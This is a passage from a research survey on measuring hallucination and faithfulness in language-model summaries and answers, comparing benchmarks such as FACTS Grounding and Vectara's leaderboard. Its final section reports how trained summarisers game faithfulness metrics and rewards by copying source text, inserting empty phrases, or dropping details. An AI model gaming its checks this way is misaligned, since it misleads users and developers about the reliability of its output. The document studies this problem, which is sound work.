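Searching for evidence is expensive. Scoring 400 GPT-4o answers with the original version of VeriScore cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained smaller models to do it. *EAVer* (2026) points out that checking each claim separately repeats searches, so its system groups related claims, keeps the evidence for reuse, and skips the search when it is confident. Skipping searches saves money but relies on the judge model's memory, and ChatGPT did poorly when judging from memory in 2023.

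The same methods can check a summary against outside evidence, so that a true statement missing from the source document no longer counts as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach when comparing human and model summaries.

### Faithful to documents but wrong from memory

A model with a document only needs to find the relevant facts and restate them. To answer from memory, a model must have learned the facts in training, and it learns facts less well when they rarely appear in the training text. ChatGPT's FActScore, for example, drops for obscure people. A model can therefore be good at restating facts from a document and bad at answering from memory, or the reverse.

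Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested the same models on both. In the document test, an answer counted as accurate only if it dealt with the request and the document supported all its claims. The memory test asked for single facts that appear in Wikipedia, without access to a search tool. Three models had almost the same score on documents:

| | Accurate with a document | Correct from memory | Declined to answer from memory |
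|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 5.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was as faithful to documents as Gemini 3 Pro, but less than half as accurate when answering from memory. It rarely declined to answer, so about two-thirds of the answers it gave were wrong.

The two columns are scored by different rules, so the gap between a model's two scores means little by itself. One unsupported claim is enough to fail a long answer in the document test, while the memory test includes only questions that five other models had all failed. Comparing models within a column avoids this problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two judges for the document test, which may have raised their scores there, but hardly enough to explain a 46-point difference on the memory test.

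Newer models still make many errors when answering from memory. Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, has the highest accuracy on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, at 68%.

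## How faithful are chat models to their documents today?

Published failure rates for GPT-5 range from under 4% to 30%. The low figure is the share of individual facts that the source does not support, and the high figure is the share of whole answers that fail a test. A chat model's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it.

### Human and model summaries in 2026

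Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They collected the summaries between March and May, so the comparison doesn't include later models such as GPT-6 Astra. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and European Union laws in 24 languages.

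Four automatic metrics, including FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, checked the claims in each summary against outside evidence, so they measured factuality rather than faithfulness. The human summaries scored higher on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. The method may favour the human summaries because many of them are public, such as the EU's official summaries of its laws, and a web search for evidence could return the human summary itself.

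Liu and colleagues also checked the claims against the source alone. On this check, the human summaries fell below the average of the five models on only one dataset, the scientific papers. The human "summaries" of those papers are news stories for general readers, which explain terms that the papers don't. In XSum, by contrast, about 77% of the human references departed from their articles.

Crowd workers who did not know which summaries people had written rated those summaries higher than the models' for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. They rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones. The faithfulness ratings for the web novels deserve less weight, since a rater would have to read a very long source to check a summary. Because the models might have seen the public summaries in training, Liu and colleagues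 hired 81 people to write new ones, and the human summaries' lead grew.

The prompt accounts for some of the gap in faithfulness between human and model summaries. On a sample of 120 documents, the human summaries were judged more faithful in 68% of comparisons when the models had detailed instructions, and in 74% when the prompt was a single sentence. Asking each model to check and revise its draft lowered the figure to 64%.

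### Supported facts in conversation summaries

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models from 2025 or earlier on 1,800 conversations. The only instruction was to summarise the conversation. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to split the summaries into about 1.1 million facts and check whether the conversation supported each one. The faithfulness score, which is the share of supported facts, ranged from 91.0% for GLM-Z1-9B, a small open model, to 96.4% for GPT-5.

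| | Average length, in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 215 | 93.1% | 93.9% | 92.7% | 88.7% |
| Customer service | 266 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| Medical consultations | 1,074 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 92.6% |
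| Screenplays | 12,868 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| **All conversations** | **4,394** | **96.4%** | **96.3%** | **95.6%** | **91.0%** |

Most models did worst on everyday chat, although those conversations are the shortest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to everyday chat being open-ended and informal. The same pattern would appear if the checker made more mistakes on informal talk.

The summaries averaged about 22 facts each. At a score of 96.4%, 55% of summaries with 22 facts would contain at least one unsupported fact if errors occurred independently. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would make the share lower.

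When error rates are this low, the checker's own mistakes matter. The checker, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% on 2,625 facts that people had labelled, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o. If it wrongly rejected 2% of supported facts, those mistakes would account for more than half of GPT-5's measured errors. Zhou and colleagues did not use any of the tested models as a judge, but DeepSeek-V3.2 comes from the same developer as two of them. Its rankings correlated strongly with those of two other judges.

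In five pairs of related models, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 0 to 1.4 points lower on faithfulness than the ordinary version, but it covered more of the important content. DeepSeek-R1, for example, included 71.7% of the key facts, compared with 60.1% for DeepSeek-V3, while scoring half a point lower on faithfulness.

### FACTS Grounding and answers that evade the request

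A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, designed a benchmark that closes off this route. Each of its 1,719 examples gives the model a system instruction, a document and a user's request. As Google DeepMind (2024) explains, the response then goes through two checks:

1. A "quality judge" decides whether the response properly addresses the request. If it does not, the response is ineligible and fails.
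2. A "grounding judge" decides whether the document supports the response.

If a user asks why a company's profit fell and the model replies only that the company published its annual results in March, the reply fails at the first step, even if the document supports every word. The original version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o as judges and averaged their results, so that no single developer's model decided the score.

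The second version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, uses newer judges. Among 15 models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored lowest, at 29.3%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the public leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmarks.

These scores also count answers that did not address the request as failures, so they do not mean that a quarter of the best model's answers contain hallucinations. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, but the total does not show whether it made more unsupported claims or gave more inadequate answers.

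### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known table of hallucination rates comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection and correction. For its leaderboard, every model summarises the same fixed set of articles once. A trained detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores each summary between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do.

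Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* began in 2023 and had covered more than 160 models by 2025. By then the top models had similar scores, so Vectara rebuilt the test late that year.

| | Original leaderboard | Rebuilt leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median of 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Material | BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia, Daily Mail and similar sources | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
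| Detector in 2025 | HHEM-2.1-Open | Vectara's commercial HHEM |

Vectara classes about half of the new articles as high-complexity text, such as a manual explaining which pins on a chip control how it starts up. Under the new prompt, models must use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length.

Vectara reports that hallucination rates rose sharply for the top models. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger models known for their reasoning did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%, missed the top 25.

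The articles, the prompt and the detector all changed at the same time, so we can't attribute the rise to harder text alone. But within the new test, rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length.

Vectara ranks models only on the articles they summarise, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining the hard ones. The company publishes the share of articles each model answered, and its top-25 list includes only models that answered at least 95%. Even so, a model that answered 95% with a 3.3% hallucination rate would have a rate of about 8% if it had hallucinated on all the articles it declined.

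### Rankings by HHEM and by FaithJudge

The rates also depend on how many errors HHEM detects. Tamber and colleagues, most of them at Vectara, found that the open version averaged 66% balanced accuracy on four datasets. On the clear cases in FaithBench, its balanced accuracy and F1 score together imply that it caught only about 8% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed about 97% of the consistent ones.

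FaithBench is an unfair test of HHEM's usual accuracy, because Bao and colleagues chose articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. The result still suggests that the original leaderboard missed many subtle errors. The commercial version of HHEM used on the rebuilt leaderboard may be better.

FaithJudge, the LLM judge that is given human annotations of other summaries of the same article, comes closer to the human ranking of ten models from 2024 than the HHEM leaderboard does. Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking is 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the leaderboard. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.29 could easily arise by chance.

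HHEM's ranking disagrees with the human one, perhaps partly because they use different articles. The original leaderboard ranks models on about 1,000 articles, while the human ranking uses the 75 difficult ones in FaithBench. A model could summarize ordinary articles faithfully but do poorly on those 75.

FaithJudge's overall rate is also close to the human one. With o3-mini as the judge, it flagged 56% of the 750 FaithBench summaries, while people had marked 53% as containing unwanted hallucinations. The rates are close because FaithJudge's mistakes mostly cancel out. It missed 74 of the summaries people had marked and flagged 99 that they had not. Neither percentage applies to summaries of ordinary articles.

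Tamber and colleagues now run a separate leaderboard based on FaithJudge. Besides summaries, it covers answers to questions and short overviews written from structured data.

### Why the tests rank models differently

The three tests that give a rate for each model do not agree on which is most faithful.

| | Facts supported (Zhou and colleagues) | Summaries flagged by HHEM (Vectara) | Answers passed (FACTS Grounding) |
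|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | Over 10% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | Over 10% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 3.3% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.1% | | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 13.6% | 69.0% |

GPT-5 has a higher share of supported facts than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but its summaries are flagged at least three times as often. This could be because they contain more facts, which gives each summary more chances to include an error. In the conversation study, GPT-5's summaries included 81.7% of the key facts and Flash Lite's included 57.1%. Suppose one model states 30 facts per summary and gets 3.6% of them wrong, while another states 15 and gets 4.4% wrong. If the errors are independent, 67% of the first model's summaries contain an error, compared with 49% of the second's.

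The same arithmetic may explain why source length has opposite effects in two of the tests. Vectara found that summaries of longer articles were more likely to contain hallucinations, whereas most models in the conversation study had their highest share of supported facts on long meetings. A longer article allows a longer summary, which has more chances to include an error. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can see which models keep their hallucination rates low by writing short summaries.

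The share of summaries with an error is more useful to someone who will read a summary without checking it. The share of supported facts is fairer for comparing models that write at different lengths.

### Comparing these rates with those of 2020

People found errors in roughly 70% to 90% of the XSum summaries of 2020 and 2021. HHEM now flags between 3% and 14% of summaries by well-known chat models, but the two ranges can't be read as a trend.

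The older systems had learned from XSum's reference summaries to write one sentence that often included facts from outside the article, whereas Vectara tells chat models not to use outside knowledge. The older error rates come from people who looked for any unsupported detail, while the newer ones come from a detector that has missed many errors. When Vectara changed its leaderboard and reran existing models, their rates went up, which shows that the test itself affects the results.

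Even if we convert the old figures to errors per fact, how much chat models seem to have improved on older systems depends on which dataset we use for comparison. In the FRANK data, the best XSum system had errors in 84% of its one-sentence summaries. If each sentence states four facts and errors are independent, about 37% of the facts were wrong. On CNN/DailyMail, the best systems had errors in about a quarter of their three-sentence summaries, or 2.4% of facts under the same assumptions. GPT-5's figure for conversations is 3.6%, which is far below the XSum figure but no better than the CNN/DailyMail one. The CNN/DailyMail systems copied much of their text, which kept their error rates low.

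A fair comparison would run old and new systems on the same articles with the same length limit. This is practical because researchers still use BART. The articles should be recent, because current models have probably seen XSum and CNN/DailyMail in training, as Liu and colleagues point out. Annotators should judge all the summaries by the same rule, without knowing which system wrote them, and record how much of the article each summary covers.

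In the conversation study, which used an automatic judge, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) summarised the same conversations under the same instruction. GPT-5 included far more of the key facts (81.7%, up from 59.6%), but its faithfulness was almost identical (96.4%, compared with 96.3%). Google's models have not become steadily more faithful either. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower share of supported facts than Gemini 2.0 Flash (95.1%, compared with 95.7%), and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Grounding.

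## What happens when systems are selected or trained to score well?

Developers also use faithfulness metrics to pick the best of several summaries or as a training signal. Scores then usually rise, but the system may be making fewer errors, copying more, saying less, or still making errors that the metric misses. Telling these apart requires both human ratings and measures of copying and length, and many studies lack one or the other.

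### Easy ways to score well

The simplest way for a system to score well is to copy from the article. An article's first sentence always passes an entailment check, so Maynez and colleagues warn that entailment scores can "easily be gamed". Wang and colleagues note that a full copy of the article gets the maximum QAGS score.

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) compared BART models that copied from the source text to different degrees. The models that copied more got higher average scores from FactCC, DAE and an entailment model. Copied text contains fewer errors, so the higher scores are partly deserved, but they don't show that a system has become better at rewriting.

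Copying source sentences into a summary can also hide an error. The three-sentence summary that SummaC-ZS scored at 0.67 had sentence scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Adding two copied sentences, each scoring about 1, would raise the average to 0.80 without removing the false sentence. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested this in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* by adding random source sentences to summaries with known errors. On four of the six metrics they tried, including SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and MiniCheck, this often raised scores at least as much as human corrections of the errors did.

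Even empty phrases can raise a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build the unfinished phrase "the document discusses". Adding this phrase, or a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document, raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

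These phrases barely changed the scores GPT-4o-mini gave when prompted as a judge, but the model sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace altered documents to state something false, it scored a true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

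### Selecting the summary with the best score

For each of the 500 XSum articles in their study, Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of the four systems' summaries had the highest entailment probability. The table compares these picks with the summaries from the best single system.

| | Faithful | Faithful, or unfaithful but true | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the BERT-based Transformer | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.4 |
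| Highest entailment probability | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.9 |
| The same, after training the entailment model on human labels | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.3 |

The improvement also appears in the human labels, but it is modest, at 23 more faithful summaries out of 500. Selection can't help when all four candidates are unfaithful, and more than two-thirds of the chosen summaries were still unfaithful. ROUGE fell partly because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores. Training on human labels recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE but added only one more faithful summary. The comparison didn't measure copying, so some of the improvement could come from choosing summaries that stayed closer to the article.

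### How much faithfulness copying can buy

Ladhak and colleagues worked out how faithful a system would be if it simply copied more:

1. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of words in the reference summary that also occur in the source.
2. They trained a separate BART model on each group, without any method for improving faithfulness.
3. Three crowd workers judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.
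4. They plotted faithfulness against the coverage of each model's output and joined the points into a curve.

A method above the curve is more faithful than expected for its level of copying. The table gives results on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story. The last column is a straight-line estimate between the nearest points on the curve.

| | Coverage | Faithful | Expected from the curve |
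|---|---|---|---|
| BART, lowest-coverage quarter of the data | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| BART, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| BART, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| BART, highest-coverage quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| BART, all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training that ignores words DAE rejects | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

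Loss truncation and the DAE method each improved on ordinary BART by three or four points, but both stayed below the curve. On Wikihow, a collection of instructions with one-sentence summaries, loss truncation again fell below the curve, but the DAE method rose above it. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from copying.

The Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. The curve is nearly flat at this level of coverage, so the extra copying would account for less than one point of either gain. Still, neither method did better than BART trained on a suitable quarter of the data. With 200 articles per system, differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

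The selector in the last row is a version of FactCC trained further on the human judgements. It takes one summary from each of the four quarter models and, among those it classifies as faithful, picks the one with the lowest coverage. Its choices were about as faithful as ordinary BART's summaries and reused far fewer source words, so copying can't explain the result. When the human judgements themselves were used to choose, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, at similar coverage. That figure is too optimistic, because the same judgements were used to choose and score the summaries, but it suggests that a faithful rewording was usually available.

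Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the amount of copying without retraining the model. As the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for each copied passage:

$$\lambda_h(\ell) = 2^{-\ell^2/h^2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the passage in words and $h$ sets the strength of the discount. With $h = 4$, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight cuts it to a sixteenth. People judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries at each setting. For BART trained on CNN/DailyMail, the share of factual sentences fell from 91.2% with no discount to 76.7% with the strongest discount.

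Their results also help answer a question that the *FEQA* study left open, whether XSum systems make more errors because they rewrite more or because of their training data. At an equal level of rewriting (50% on their scale), Dreyer and colleagues estimate that 84.4% of sentences from the CNN/DailyMail model are factual, compared with 56.7% from the XSum model. This suggests that the training data affects factuality beyond the amount of rewriting. But the XSum figure is an extrapolation, since that model's output never scored below 56%, even with a reward for copying.

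### Entailment as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a system generates text, receives a score for it, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the 11-billion-parameter entailment model from *TRUE* to score summaries by a T5 model of the same size. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward is

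$$(1-\alpha)\,\log p(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original summariser and $\pi$ is the one in training. The second term penalises summaries that the original model would have found unlikely, to stop the system from forgetting how to summarise. A larger $\alpha$ makes this penalty stronger.

Three people rated each system's summaries of 100 XSum articles and were told to reject a summary for even a slight unsupported detail. The other figures are for the full test set.

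| | Entailed, according to the reward model | Supported, according to people | Salient, according to people | ROUGE-1 | Length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Training only on references that the reward model accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

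This is good evidence of a real improvement. The weaker penalty doubled the share of summaries that people judged to be supported, a gain far too large to be chance even with only 100 articles. Copying explains little of the gain, because the average length of the copied word sequences rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

The summaries became shorter and vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the α = 0.2 run whose entailment verdict had changed during training, nearly always from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them the system had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something more general, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of that they landed in Florida. Still, raters judged more of the summaries salient (containing the important information) than before.

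Training removed most of the errors that the reward model could detect but few of the others. The reward model accepted about 37 percentage points more summaries than people did before training, and 38 points more afterwards. Of the 39 summaries that most raters still rejected, 28 added a small detail such as a name, number or job title, and the reward model had accepted most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not give his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model accepts such details because it has already learned them.

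Cao, Dong and Cheung had earlier trained BART on XSum with a penalty for each name, date or number that their classifier labelled false. The share of these details that the classifier labelled true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. The share of new word pairs stayed at about 74%, so the system was not simply copying more. Scores from DAE, which was not used in the training, also rose, from 34.6 to 40.8. But no human raters checked the summaries, and the largest gain was on the classifier that supplied the reward, so it is unclear how many errors the training removed.

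### Preferences from two weak metrics

Any one metric misses some errors, so Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combined two. One was SummaC-Conv, and the other was SBERTScore, which measures how close sentences are in meaning. Their method works as follows:

1. The summariser writes two similar summaries of an article, for example its two most probable ones. Because the wording is so close, a difference in score is more likely to reflect a difference in facts.
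2. Both metrics score the two summaries.
3. If the metrics disagree about which is better, the pair is dropped. This happened for 27% to 37% of pairs.
4. The remaining pairs train the summariser to give the preferred summary a higher probability relative to the other.

The table shows results on XSum. In the last column, ChatGPT compared the overall quality of summaries from before and after this training.

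| | AlignScore, before → after | ROUGE-L, before → after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 59.7 → 75.8 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

Dropping the disputed pairs raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons across XSum and a set of Reddit posts, and lowered it in the other five. The gains were large for the older models and small for the newer ones.

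Only automatic systems were used to confirm these gains. AlignScore is a better check than SummaC-Conv would be, because it was not part of the training signal. But both are based on entailment, and the empty phrases that Ramprasad and Wallace tried raised both scores, so a summariser could learn to exploit a weakness they share. ChatGPT also labelled more of the summaries written after training as error-free. When it chose the old summaries over the new ones, its stated reason was that they had more detail. At least part of the gain therefore came from leaving out details that might have been wrong.

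### Rewards for longer answers

Similar problems occur when developers train chat models to write factual answers. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five such training methods in 2026, and none fully reproduced its published gains. They found that the rewards favoured length, format or brevity, and that the choice of reward mattered more than the training algorithm. One method, FactGRPO, rewards every claim that the evidence supports, whether or not it answers the question. After training, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, a fault that a metric based only on support can't detect.

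*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models writing long answers from retrieved documents exploit faithfulness rewards by copying, and that common defences "only move the hack". It also cites theoretical work showing that a penalty for drifting from the original model does not prevent such exploitation when the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. Roit and colleagues used this kind of penalty, but their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, still learned to raise its entailment score by writing summaries half as long as the references.
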